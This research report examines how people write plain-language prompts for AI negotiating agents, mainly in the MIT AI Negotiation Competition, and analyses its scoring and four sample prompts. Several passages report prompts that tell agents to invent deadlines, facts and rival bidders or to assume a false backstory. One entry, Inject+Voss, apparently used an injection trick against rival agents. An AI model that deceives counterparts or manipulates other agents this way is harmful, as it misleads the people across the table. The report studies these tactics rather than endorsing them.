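# The Instructions People Write for AI Negotiators

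## What does it mean to instruct an AI negotiator in plain language?

An AI negotiator is a computer program that bargains on someone's behalf. It exchanges messages with the other side, makes and answers offers, and either closes a deal or ends the talks without one. Such programs have existed since the 1990s, but users had to direct the early ones with numbers and fixed rules. Newer ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer ordinary prose, so users can tell them in everyday words what to get and how to behave.

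In this report, the principal is the person the agent negotiates for, who writes or dictates its instructions. The agent is the language model that exchanges messages and can accept an offer on the principal's behalf. The counterpart is the other party, which may be a person but in most of the research is another agent. A prompt is any text that someone gives a model to direct it.

Most tasks that people give language models involve one person and some passive material, such as documents or code. In a negotiation, as *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out, the agent also talks to someone whose interests may conflict with those of the person it serves. It has to deal with that party while staying loyal to its principal.

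### From the principal's words to the agent's messages

Along with the principal's instructions, the model needs to know what is for sale, which side it is on and what happens if the talks fail. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. For each negotiation, the researchers assembled a single system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the conversation starts. It opened with a preface instructing the model to "pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation" and to base all its behavior on the advice it was about to get. The agent's role, such as buyer or tenant, and the facts of the case came next, followed by the participant's own prompt.

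Once the conversation begins, the model takes in the system prompt and the messages so far at every turn, then writes the next message. Each time, it has to work out what an instruction such as "be firm" means in reply to the current offer, because no intermediate step converts the instruction into a number. The principal neither writes nor approves the wording. The same prompt can also lead to somewhat different conversations, because models choose their words with some randomness. Vaccaro and colleagues set this randomness low after pilot tests in which agents kept closer to their prompts at the low setting.

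In the pilot tests, agents followed the participants' strategies significantly more often with the preface than without it, which suggests that models have negotiating habits of their own. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes how, when the two sides' goals conflict, a model can disclose private information too early, accommodate too much, and prefer an agreement even when the terms are bad for its principal. Habits like these are likely to guide the model wherever the prompt gives no instruction.

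### Negotiation software before language models

*Kasbah*, a 1996 paper by Chavez and Maes from the MIT Media Lab, described a website where people created agents to buy and sell goods for them. A seller could guide the agent only by filling in a form and choosing two further settings. The form took a deadline, a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, and one of three curves (linear, quadratic or cubic) along which the asking price would fall. The settings determined whether the agent needed the seller's approval before closing a deal and whether it sent an email when it had found one.

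It was enough to make the agent's behavior almost entirely predictable. In the paper's demonstration, a selling agent offers an ace of spades at 100, with a floor of 50 and a little under four minutes to find a buyer. On the linear curve, with t for the time elapsed and T for the time allowed, its asking price is

asking price = 100 − 50 × (t / T)

and so stands at 75 when half the time has gone. One of the buying agents wants any spade, starts at 70 and will rise to 110 over nearly five minutes. Anyone with a pencil can work out that the two prices cross a little below 82, after about 83 seconds.

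Later systems added refinement without changing the principle. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, built a rule-based negotiator for a simulated freight market. On the seller's side, it accepts an offer once the price clears a threshold:

threshold = F + (G − F) × (1 − τ / T)^γ

Here G is the program's target price, F is a floor set slightly above the worst price it is allowed to accept, τ is the current turn, T is the number of turns available, and γ is a constant that bends the curve. The threshold starts near G and falls to F as the turns run out. On its last turn, the program accepts anything above the worst permitted price. In its counteroffers, each concession is a fixed fraction of the one before. Any negotiator in this market that makes an offer outside its permitted range automatically forfeits that negotiation.

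The user had to supply still more for bargaining over several terms at once. GENIUS, a research platform that has hosted a yearly competition between negotiating programs since 2010, requires a fixed list of issues and a utility function for each party, which is a formula that scores every possible outcome by adding up points. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes the whole earlier tradition as structured and free of language.

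Plain language lets a principal give instructions that such forms had no box for. She can ask for a tone or a persona, rank her priorities without putting weights on them, or attach a condition that no designer foresaw, such as taking a little less for her grandmother's armchair from someone who will sit in it. Kasbah's agents could ask each other about an item and its price and accept or reject an offer, but they had no way to be polite.

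Plain-language instructions are less precise than code, especially about limits. In Kasbah, the lowest acceptable price was part of the program, so the asking price could not fall below it, whereas a model given the same limit in a prompt will usually, but not always, follow it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared several small OpenAI models with human negotiators and found that some of the models, when playing sellers, often revealed their reservation price (the worst price they would accept) early in the talks, although their instructions forbade it. Newer models follow instructions better, but a prompt still can't guarantee that a model will keep to a limit, as Kasbah's code did.

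Some prompt writers make plain-language instructions more precise. The prompt that *TERMS-Bench* (2026) gives to a buying agent states the payoff as a formula: the reservation price minus the price paid if there is a deal, and zero otherwise. It also includes hard rules against accepting a price above the reservation price or disclosing that limit. Another approach, used in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, is to put the offer in a structured field alongside the prose, so that ordinary code can read the price without interpreting a sentence.

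The older approach still has its uses. In the freight market studied by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, where price was the only issue, nine language models lost significantly to the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The models were small enough to run on a single workstation, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. It does show that fluent writing can't replace a good pricing rule in a negotiation over price alone.

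### How researchers score a negotiation

The simplest case is a single-issue negotiation, in which the parties bargain over price alone. Researchers also call it distributive, since every dollar one side gains, the other loses. Suppose a woman is selling a used chair. A furniture store would give her $40 for it, and the buyer could get the same chair from another store for $120. These are the parties' outside options, meaning what each of them gets if there is no deal. Negotiation textbooks call an outside option a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Any price between $40 and $120 leaves both better off than going to a store, so they have $80 to divide.

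Value claimed is what one party gains from the negotiation. For the seller it is the price minus her outside option, and for the buyer it is his outside option minus the price. With outside options of $40 for her and $120 for him, a deal at $100 gives her $60 and him $20. If they fail to agree, which researchers call an impasse, both get nothing. The seller can still sell her chair to the store for $40, but she could have done that without negotiating. Vaccaro and colleagues measure from the outside option rather than the reservation price because the outside option is an actual alternative, while the point at which somebody walks away is a matter of personal judgment.

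At any price p, the seller's gain and the buyer's gain add up to (p − 40) + (120 − p) = 80. The price determines only how they split the $80, and they lose it only if they fail to agree. Suppose one selling agent holds out for $100 and closes half its negotiations, while another settles for $80 and closes nine in ten. The first gains an average of $60 per completed deal and the second gains $40. If impasses count as zero, the averages are $30 and $36. A study comparing instructions can therefore rank the same two agents either way, depending on which average it reports.

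In a multi-issue negotiation, also called integrative, the parties settle several terms that they value differently, so the total value they can share is no longer fixed. For example, a landlord and a tenant might have to agree on the rent and the length of the lease. The tenant cares mostly about the rent, so a low rent is worth 100 points to him, while a high rent is worth only 40 to the landlord. The landlord cares mostly about keeping the flat occupied, so a long lease is worth 100 points to her, while a short lease is worth only 40 to the tenant. On each issue, a party gets nothing for the opposite outcome and half the points for a compromise.

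| Deal | Landlord | Tenant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise on both issues | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Low rent, long lease | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| High rent, short lease | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Splitting every difference leaves 60 points unused, even though it looks fair. Both parties do better if each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, which negotiation researchers call logrolling. The last column shows value created, the parties' combined gain. To find the better deal, the agents have to learn something about each other's priorities, which they won't do by habitually meeting in the middle. Scoring conventions also differ here. In the multi-issue exercises of Vaccaro and colleagues, each side received 500 of a possible 3,500 points for an impasse, rather than zero.

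Counterpart satisfaction is how the other side rates the outcome, the process and the relationship after a negotiation. The studies call it subjective value and measure it with a standard questionnaire. It matters most to people who must keep dealing with each other, such as a landlord and a tenant. When the counterpart is an AI agent, a model fills in the questionnaire, and its ratings may not match a person's. To check, Vaccaro and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of negotiations that humans had already rated and asked it to answer from the human's point of view. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.576 over 228 cases, so the model's ratings track human ones, though loosely. The same researchers also measured efficiency by the number of messages an agent needed to reach agreement.

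### What a short instruction leaves open

Suppose the woman with the chair writes only "get a good price but stay friendly". Her agent knows from the case facts that the store would pay $40, but not that the buyer would pay up to $120, which is his private information. The agent therefore can't be sure whether a price is good. If it sells the chair for $70, she gets $30 more than the store would pay, which looks respectable, but the buyer gets the other $50 of the $80 between their limits.

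The agent must also choose an opening price, how quickly to lower it and where to stop. It must decide whether to mention the store's offer, and whether it may hint at another interested buyer who does not exist. If the buyer makes a final offer of $55, being friendly could mean declining politely or giving in. The "but" in her instruction implies that the two aims may conflict, but she doesn't say which takes priority. Kasbah's form would have required her to set the target, the floor and how quickly to concede before her agent could start. Here the model makes all these choices, and she may never notice that they were needed.

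Imas, Lee and Misra argue in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) that a prompt is what economists call an incomplete contract, one that cannot give instructions for every contingency. In their experiment, participants wrote playbooks for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller's alternative was to trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer's was to buy from a dealer for $22,000, but the playbooks had to work for other values too. An employer who cannot foresee everything can pay a human agent a commission to align the agent's interests with their own, but a language model's objectives are opaque by comparison. Imas and colleagues call this problem "specification hazard", meaning that results depend less on incentives and more on whether the model's aims match those of the person it represents.

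Writing more detailed instructions only partly helps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks, none specific to bargaining, by including some in the prompt and leaving others out. Models often met the requirements that were left out, but they did so inconsistently and were more likely to fail after a developer updated the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse, because the models of the time struggled with long and complex instructions. A principal therefore has to choose which requirements to include.

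### Negotiating agents in use

Companies already rely on such agents for real contracts. In 2022, Walmart began using Pactum's automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) notes that the resulting terms are binding. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* lists two products for consumers, Pine AI, which negotiates bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls local businesses about prices and availability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run two experimental marketplaces in which agents traded for real people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) observes that in procurement, an agent's offers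 and concessions directly determine its principal's terms, and a systematic error can recur in every contract the agent handles.

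## How did the largest prompt-writing competition work?

The largest body of evidence on instructing AI negotiators comes from the MIT AI Negotiation Competition. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, it took place online in February 2025. Entrants wrote prompts, the organizers turned each prompt into an agent, and every agent negotiated with every other. Vaccaro and colleagues, who ran the contest, released their results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026.

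The competition's format came from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 asked experts for computer programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The winning program, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied the other side's previous move. It never beat an opponent head-to-head, according to Católica Lisbon, a Portuguese business school, but it had the highest total score across all its matches.

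Axelrod's programs played the same opponent over many rounds and could punish it for an earlier defection. The MIT agents kept no memory from one negotiation to the next, so no agent could build a reputation. Entrants in the MIT competition also wrote prose for a language model to interpret, while Axelrod's wrote code. Jared Curhan, the negotiation professor on the MIT team, presented the first findings in March 2025, with Axelrod as discussant, at a summit of the Program on Negotiation (2025), a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts.

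### Entrants and practice

Vaccaro and colleagues recruited through social media, university mailing lists and professional networks, and accepted everyone who applied. Of the 278 people who took part, 254 entered the preliminary round and 197 entered the final, so 173 entered both, 81 entered only the preliminary round and 24 entered only the final. About a quarter of participants came from the United States, 18% from Europe and 10% from India, and men outnumbered women by nearly three to one.

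About 31% of entrants reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, rising to 37% among the finalists. Fewer entrants, 19%, had a considerable or extensive background in computer science, and 44% had little or none. Only 4% had no experience with AI. The prizes were public recognition, an online negotiation course and free admission to the summit, so most entrants were people who found the problem interesting.

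Before the preliminary round, entrants could practice in a sandbox. They could write as many prompts as they liked and watch the messages as two AI negotiators, each following one of the prompts, haggled over a used lamp. Each entrant then submitted a favorite prompt without knowing that it would be used to negotiate the price of a used table. The organizers wanted entrants to see the difference between a prompt that suits one case and one that works in general.

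After learning how their agents had done, entrants had five days to use an improved sandbox, which added a rental negotiation between a landlord and a tenant. In the final, the agents negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The job contract was the least like anything the entrants had practiced.

### Counting the negotiations

In the final, each of the 197 agents met its 196 opponents twice per exercise, once in each role. An agent that had sold the chair to a rival also had to buy it from that rival, so nobody benefited from always having the easier side. The number of negotiations in each exercise was therefore

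197 × 196 = 38,612

with 392 for each agent. The preliminary round had 254 agents and one exercise, which makes 254 × 253 = 64,262. The total is

64,262 + 3 × 38,612 = 180,098

In places, the supplement to the preprint describes each pair as meeting "exactly once", but 254 agents form only 32,131 pairs, half the number of negotiations reported. Older figures also still circulate. In the first version of the preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues counted 253 participants from more than 50 countries and about 120,000 negotiations, close to the 115,836 of the final alone. For the journal version, MIT Sloan gives over 40 countries and over 180,000 negotiations.

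| Exercise | Agents | Negotiations | Ended in a deal | Lowest and highest agent | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (preliminary) | 254 | 64,262 | 75% | 9% and 96% | 7.4 |
| Chair (final) | 197 | 38,612 | 68% | 40% and 86% | 10.4 |
| Job contract (final) | 197 | 38,612 | 69% | 44% and 84% | 12.6 |
| Rental contract (final) | 197 | 38,612 | 63% | 39% and 87% | 19.9 |

Between a quarter and more than a third of the negotiations ended without a deal. In the chair exercise, a deal was always possible because the outside options were the $40 and $120 of the earlier example, but in about a third of the negotiations the two sides lost the $80 they could have shared.

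Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that deals were rarer in the final because its cases were more complex. The results support this only in part, since negotiations over the chair, where price was the only term, produced no more deals than those over the job contract. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Taivo Pungas, an executive at the negotiation company Pactum whose agent was among the best at claiming value, instead blames agents that never discussed all the terms. That may well explain why some rental negotiations failed, but it can't explain why agents failed to agree on a price for the chair.

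To decide how many negotiations each agent needed, the organizers used the preliminary results to simulate 1,000 competitions at each of several sizes. They found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time. With 392 negotiations per agent, luck in individual conversations has little effect on the ranking. A different set of opponents could still change the ranking, because a tactic that works against some agents may fail against others.

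### One model and one prompt for every role

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Using one model throughout makes it possible to trace differences between agents to their prompts. But the results come from a single model, which is much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Vaccaro and colleagues chose it because it was fast and cheap and had followed complex prompts closely in pilot tests. By their token counts and prices, a thousand chair negotiations cost about $0.89 with GPT-4o-mini and $12.86 with the larger GPT-4o. (Their own estimates, $0.39 and $4.89, leave out the text that the models had to read.)

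The published transcripts show how poorly the model could bargain. In one, a seller opens at $100, and the buyer asks for a price closer to the $120 that a store charges for a similar chair. In another, a buyer who could have paid $120 at the store agrees to pay $126 for the chair and a small cushion. A prompt can benefit from such mistakes, and might gain much less against a model that doesn't make them.

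Two other settings probably made the prompts matter more than they would in everyday use. The organizers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to a low 0.20, and they began every system prompt with the preface telling the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation. Someone who gives a few instructions to an ordinary assistant adds no such preface, so the model's own habits have more influence.

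Even so, entrants did not have full control. Pungas recalls having only a text box and learning everything by trial and error. He did not know that the organizers placed his prompt inside a much longer one, which in his experience often overrode his instructions. He struggled even to get the agent to send a message he had worded in advance. His account is consistent with the pilot tests, which showed only that agents followed their prompts better with these settings than with others.

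Each entrant's prompt also had to work for every role, from buyer and seller to landlord and tenant. Entrants didn't know the prices or contract terms in advance, so their prompts could not name a target price or rank the terms. The organizers supplied the facts of each case, and the entrants supplied general advice on how to bargain. Someone selling her own chair would write both, and her most useful instruction might be something only she knows, such as how soon she has to move out. The competition could not measure the value of that kind of instruction.

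### Scoring the agents

The organizers told entrants in advance that they would judge the agents on four criteria: value claimed, value created (in the multi-issue exercises only), counterpart satisfaction and efficiency. So even entrants who cared only about winning had a reason to tell their agents to be polite. They might have written harsher prompts if the prize had been for the best price alone.

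The 500 points that each side received for an impasse in the multi-issue exercises added 1,000 points to the joint total. This rule has a large effect on how to read the scores for value creation. Job negotiations created 3,267 points on average, and 69% of them ended in a deal. If x is the average joint total of a completed deal, then

0.69x + 0.31 × 1,000 = 3,267

and x is about 4,285. Completed deals stayed very close to that figure, with a typical deviation of only 87 points in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. An agent's average therefore depended almost entirely on how often it reached a deal. With the lowest deal rate of any agent, 44%, the formula predicts an average of 2,445 points, and with the highest, 84%, it predicts 3,759. The actual extremes were 2,457 and 3,772. The rental contracts follow the same pattern.

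The arithmetic suggests that the gap between the best and worst agents arose because some failed to reach a deal far more often than others. Once two agents agreed, they created about the same total value regardless of their prompts. This is a simpler explanation than the one Vaccaro and colleagues give, which is that the best agents were better at finding mutually beneficial terms.

Counterpart satisfaction, which the agents rated on a seven-point questionnaire, also depended heavily on whether they reached a deal. After a completed chair sale, the ratings clustered tightly around 5.7, whereas people's ratings would presumably vary more. The average over all chair negotiations was 4.96, which implies an average of about 3.4 after an impasse.

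The check of AI ratings against human ones has limits too. The correlation was 0.576, which when squared means the model's ratings account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. The human ratings came from a separate experiment by Vaccaro, in which people negotiated with other people, with chatbots, or with chatbots that a person secretly controlled. The researchers used a fresh model with no negotiating prompt for the check, but the ratings in the competition came from the competing agents themselves. The check doesn't cover how instructions such as despising an opponent might change an agent's answers to the questionnaire.

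The organizers also let people negotiate against the agents. In the first version of the preprint, they reported 1,550 negotiations involving 259 people. Spread over 197 agents, that would be about eight negotiations per agent, and the organizers estimated that a reliable ranking needed at least 100 per agent. Harvard Law School's *The MIT AI Negotiation Competition* (2025), a notice for a talk that April, invited the audience to negotiate in a second phase. The later version of the preprint covers only negotiations between agents.

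### Measuring warmth and dominance

To compare the prompts by style, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, score each one from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. They gave it a definition of each quality and explained that a prompt could be high or low on both. One prompt cast the agent as a therapist who builds rapport and then uses whatever it learns to get a better deal. It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. The prompt "Be the worst negotiator possible" scored 0 on both.

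One of the researchers then scored a random fifth of the prompts by hand. The agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The statistic is an intraclass correlation, which for two raters is

ICC = (F − 1) / (F + 1)

F compares how much the prompts differ from one another with how much the raters disagree about them. For warmth, F was 8.07, which gives 7.07 / 9.07 = 0.78. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as absolute agreement, but the formula measures consistency, so adding 20 points to every GPT-4.5 score and none to the human's would not change the result. A constant difference like that would not affect an analysis of how outcomes change as warmth rises.

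The definitions of warmth and dominance are a bigger concern. The examples of warmth included advice on improving the counterpart's satisfaction, which was also a judging criterion. The examples of dominance included advice on opening offers, outside options and counteroffers, which any competent negotiator needs, even a polite one. A high dominance score may therefore reflect good preparation as much as a forceful manner.

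### What the comparisons can establish

For continuous outcomes such as value claimed, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated an equation of the form

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

where β₁ is the difference in outcome that goes with one extra point of warmth when dominance stays the same. They used a logistic version for whether a negotiation ended in a deal. Since all of an agent's results come from the same prompt, they are not independent, and the researchers widened their margins of error accordingly. Each exercise in the final supplies tens of thousands of outcomes, but only 197 prompts.

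The round robin makes the comparison between agents fair because they all faced practically the same opponents, but it can't isolate the effect of warmth because the entrants chose their own styles. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written longer or more careful ones, and the equation has no term for length, care or experience. The worst-negotiator prompt is an extreme example. It has a warmth score of 0, so its agent's failures make cold prompts look less effective, even though the agent failed because its author told it to. One such entry among 197 changes little, but less obvious differences between warm and cold prompts could together have a larger effect.

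Assigning the styles would solve this problem. Vaccaro did so in a separate experiment with human negotiators, in which she systematically varied the chatbots' warmth and dominance. The preliminary results, reported in the summit program of the Program on Negotiation, differ in part from the competition's.

Each exercise in the competition also had a fixed set of payoffs. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. Testing this would require several versions of the same case, such as one where no store will buy the chair back.

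## What do people put into their instructions?

The worst-negotiator prompt, for an agent its writer named Loser, is five words long, the shortest that Vaccaro and colleagues have published from the competition. Another, Mr. Nice Guy, is about a thousand words long. The researchers chose these two, along with The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0, to illustrate the four combinations of high and low warmth and dominance. These four prompts are extreme cases, but together they contain most of what a person can tell a negotiating agent.

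### Goals and personas

Loser contains only a goal. The Art of the Deal aims to win at any cost and tells the agent that fairness does not matter. Therapist 2.0 ranks rapport above everything else but also demands "every drop of value" from the deal, which makes the ranking hard to take literally. NegoMate, the competition's overall winner, tells the agent to list and rank its own objectives after reading the case.

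Two of the four prompts include a persona: a negotiator modeled on Donald Trump and a therapist who doesn't know why anyone sent it to negotiate. A persona saves the writer a lot of work because one line gets the model to imitate a whole manner of speaking it learned from its training text. But the writer can't choose which parts of that manner the model adopts. Personas may have been especially useful in this competition because naming a famous negotiator brings back some of the knowledge that the organizers' preface told agents to set aside.

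Mr. Nice Guy's writer gave the agent a backstory in which it has worked as an instructor, researcher and entrepreneur, and runs a group of 21,000 people, mostly students in need of furniture. An agent with this prompt could claim all of that on behalf of any principal, whether or not it was true.

### Tone and tactics

Instructions about tone can be very detailed. Mr. Nice Guy has to thank the other side for trying to "help", using that word, but only in about every second message, so that the thanks still seem sincere. It also has to alternate long and short replies without saying so. Therapist 2.0 has to repeat the counterpart's words back, name their emotions, agree with any criticism and compliment them often. The Art of the Deal has to answer challenges with personal jabs and declare victory however the talks end.

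The writers disagreed most about the opening offer. The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0 both have to start with an extreme number, and Therapist 2.0 must also ignore whatever the other side offers first. NegoMate has to avoid naming a price and ask the other side for theirs. Mr. Nice Guy has to call its opening offer a "suggestion" and back it with an emotional, a practical and a logical reason. If the other side has already made an offer, Mr. Nice Guy must praise the number for at least two sentences before proposing a different one.

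Concessions get much less attention. Kasbah's sellers had to choose a curve for lowering the price, but these four prompts leave the size and timing of each step to the model. The Art of the Deal has a rule against settling at all. Questions matter mainly in Therapist 2.0, which describes asking about the other person's life and wishes as the agent's favorite technique. The agent is also supposed to use questions to find out what alternatives the counterpart has before it makes a deal.

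### Secrets, stopping points and procedure

The instructions for the agent Therapist 2.0 say it must never reveal its outside option or its reservation price. If the other side lets either of these slip, Therapist 2.0 should push for a price close to that limit. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, may invent deadlines, facts and rival bidders, but it has no rule to keep its own outside option private.

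Some instructions give precise rules for ending a negotiation, while others give none. Therapist 2.0 must make at least one creative offer that doesn't involve money before walking away. Inject+Voss, which Pungas entered, may accept an offer only after the counterpart has repeated it five times in a row, and may never end the conversation. There is an exception for a trick covered later. Mr. Nice Guy has sections for the opening and middle of the talks but none for the close.

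Finally, some instructions set the order in which the agent does things. Before considering any offer, Therapist 2.0 must decide whether it wants the price to go up or down. Inject+Voss must ask for an offer that names every term, which fits Pungas's belief that negotiations often failed because nobody had raised all the terms. NegoMate must write a long analysis before it sends its first message.

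### Negotiation books and prompting habits

Much of this advice comes from books that long predate language models. A passage from Trump's *The Art of the Deal* is the "guiding star" of the prompt with the same name. Pungas took his agent's stock reply to any weak offer, "How am I supposed to do that?", from Chris Voss, who wrote *Never Split the Difference*. Therapist 2.0 uses the textbook terms BATNA and reservation price, but it seems to owe as much to therapy as to bargaining. Its "I feel" statements, "thought and feeling empathy", disarming and inquiry closely match the communication techniques that the psychiatrist David Burns teaches. One entrant named an agent Adaptive Tit-for-Tat Bot, after the winner of Axelrod's tournament.

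Writers opened their prompts with "You are a...", numbered their rules, put ALWAYS and NEVER in capitals, and sorted situations into cases with "if and only if", much as a programmer would. People who use language models a lot tend to write this way because they have seen models overlook things.

Some instructions seem to be written to correct particular mistakes. Therapist 2.0 includes a reminder that sellers want high prices, which a human seller wouldn't need. Its writer evidently knew that GPT-4o-mini sometimes argued for the wrong side. The prompt also includes a warning that counterparts may argue against their own interests as a ruse, though they were more likely making the same mistake.

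Writing prompts for unknown cases was difficult, and the organizers had warned entrants not to tailor them to the practice exercises. Even so, Mr. Nice Guy contains a scheme for buying a table, the item in the preliminary round. The agent is supposed to promise that ten students will each buy a table for $300, bringing the seller $3,000, and to offer $0 for the current table in return. The final had no table, and the scheme makes no sense when the agent is the seller.

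### Four prompts in the chair negotiation

Vaccaro and colleagues published one chair negotiation for each of the four agents. The agent is the seller in all four, and the outside options are again $40 for the seller and $120 for the buyer.

| Seller | Warmth | Dominance | Seller's first price | Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | $100 | Deal at $80 | $40 | $40 |
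| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | $150 | Impasse | $0 | $0 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | $150 | Deal at $126 | $86 | −$6 |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | $200 | Impasse | $0 | $0 |

Mr. Nice Guy followed its opening instructions almost line by line. It suggested $100, gave three reasons, including unplanned expenses, and asked whether this made sense. The buyer asked for a price closer to the store's $120, which a seller could have taken as a reason to charge more. Mr. Nice Guy proposed meeting in the middle at $90, although nobody had yet named a price below $100. It then came down to $85 and to $80, the only price the buyer ever offered. The two sides split the $80 equally, but nothing in the seller's messages suggests that it was aiming for this.

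As the seller, The Art of the Deal turned down much better offers. The buyer opened at $100 and then offered $125, which would have given the seller $85, more than the whole $80 available, because the buyer would have lost $5. The seller called the offer too low and asked for $140. It also revealed twice, without being asked, that the store would pay only $40 for the chair. This was the fact it most needed to hide, and it had instructions to deceive and never to show weakness. The buyer went back down to $120 and then left. The prompt's writer copied a passage from Trump's book in which Trump admits that he sometimes settles for less than he wanted, but the first rule below the passage forbids settling.

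Loser behaved in much the same way. It asked for $200, refused to move and announced in its first message that it would otherwise take $40 from the store. A sharper buyer would have offered $45, but this one pointed to the $120 price and walked away. The writer hadn't explained what makes a negotiator bad. Here the model acted stubbornly, though it could just as well have given the chair away. Two prompts with dominance scores of 0 and 100 thus produced nearly the same behavior. The scores describe what a writer asked for, which can be quite different from how the agent behaves.

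Therapist 2.0 did not reveal its outside option. It started at $150, asked what the buyer liked about the chair in the store, and came down in shrinking steps to $135, $130, $128 and $126, adding a small cushion at the end. That left the buyer $6 worse off than going to the store, since the case facts assigned no value to cushions. The extreme first price and the creative extra came from the prompt, but most of the seller's gain came from the buyer offering $125 for a chair it could get elsewhere for $120.

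Single conversations like these illustrate the prompts but don't show how well they work in general. Each agent took part in 392 chair negotiations, and the four sellers here faced four different buyers. No agent in the final averaged more than about $49 per chair negotiation, counting impasses as zero, so a gain of $86 was exceptional even for a strong agent. For two of the agents, the overall results are consistent with these conversations. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, while Therapist 2.0 was good at reaching deals and did well on value claimed, value created and counterpart satisfaction.

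### How warm and dominant the typical prompt was

Individual scores in the final ranged from 0 to at least 95 for warmth and from 0 to 100 for dominance. The averages follow from the published regressions, because a fitted line of this kind always passes through the averages of its variables. For the job negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated how the joint total varied with the warmth and dominance of both agents. Every agent met every other, so the two sides have the same average warmth, W, and the same average dominance, D:

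3,267 = 2,572 + (5.36 + 4.91) × W + (0.19 + 0.03) × D

D can't exceed 100, so the last term adds at most 22 points, and W must lie between 65 and 68.

Dominance takes another equation. The two sides of a completed chair sale share $80, so the average gain is $40. In the first version of the preprint, the regression for completed chair sales gives

40 = 36.99 − 0.035 × W + 0.067 × D

With W at 66, D is about 79. The figure for D is less certain because that version covered a slightly different set of agents and small errors in the coefficients affect it more. Still, the average entrant seems to have asked for a good deal of friendliness and even more firmness. Of the four published prompts, Therapist 2.0 is by far the closest to that average.

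Small differences in score mean little. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt only once, and Mr. Nice Guy's dominance score changed from 25 in the first version of the preprint to 20 in the later one.

### Why prompts became colder and firmer between rounds

Vaccaro and colleagues compared the preliminary and final prompts of 157 people who entered both rounds. On average, the final prompts were less warm and more dominant, even though warmer agents had done better on average in the preliminary round. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure after seeing the results led entrants to favor dominance over warmth.

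Another possible reason is that entrants watched one conversation at a time in the sandbox. An agent that gives in too easily is painful to watch, and the obvious remedy is to tell it to be firmer. A friendly agent's main advantage is that it closes somewhat more deals, a difference that shows up only over hundreds of negotiations.

Facing tough opponents may also change what people want from a negotiator. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people bargained with a bot that had a nice or nasty manner and a competitive or consensus-building strategy. None of the bots used deception. Afterward, people who had faced a competitive bot were more willing to endorse deceptive tactics for the next negotiation, and people who had faced a consensus-building bot were less willing. The bot's manner made no difference. Entrants who saw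 their agents lose to hard bargainers may have reacted similarly, although the experiment measured attitudes to deception, which is only one part of what a dominant prompt can contain.

A less psychological explanation is the scoring method. GPT-4.5 counted ordinary bargaining advice as dominance, so anyone who added tactics in the days between rounds would have raised their dominance score without becoming more aggressive. The same additions could have lowered the warmth score, because GPT-4.5 rated how much a prompt *emphasized* warmth, and two friendly sentences stand out less in a long prompt than in a short one.

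The prizes were at stake only in the final, so some people may have taken their second prompt more seriously. The new practice case doesn't look like the cause, since a rental contract with several terms gives more reason to cooperate than a price negotiation does. Dropouts can't explain the change either, because the comparison uses the same people. The organizers would have had to withhold the results from a random half of the entrants to separate the remaining explanations. I expect that better knowledge of the model and wounded pride each account for part of the shift.

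### Whether a prompt reflects its writer

Imas and colleagues collected a second large set of human-written instructions, the playbooks for buying and selling a used Toyota. Each participant saw examples of good and bad instructions, then wrote one playbook for the buyer and one for the seller, and could test them as often as they liked. The bonus was the average of the two agents' gains, divided by 1,000. For example, suppose a participant's selling agent got $21,000 for the car, which is $3,000 more than its outside option of $18,000, and their buying agent paid $20,500, which is $1,500 less than its outside option of $22,000. The average gain would be $2,250, so the bonus would be $2.25.

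The writers' characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, even though the payment rule gave everyone the same goal and so should have kept differences in taste from affecting the instructions. Imas and colleagues report that gender and personality both predicted outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans. The agents received no information about who had written their playbooks, so the writers' characteristics must have affected outcomes through what people asked for or how they worded it.

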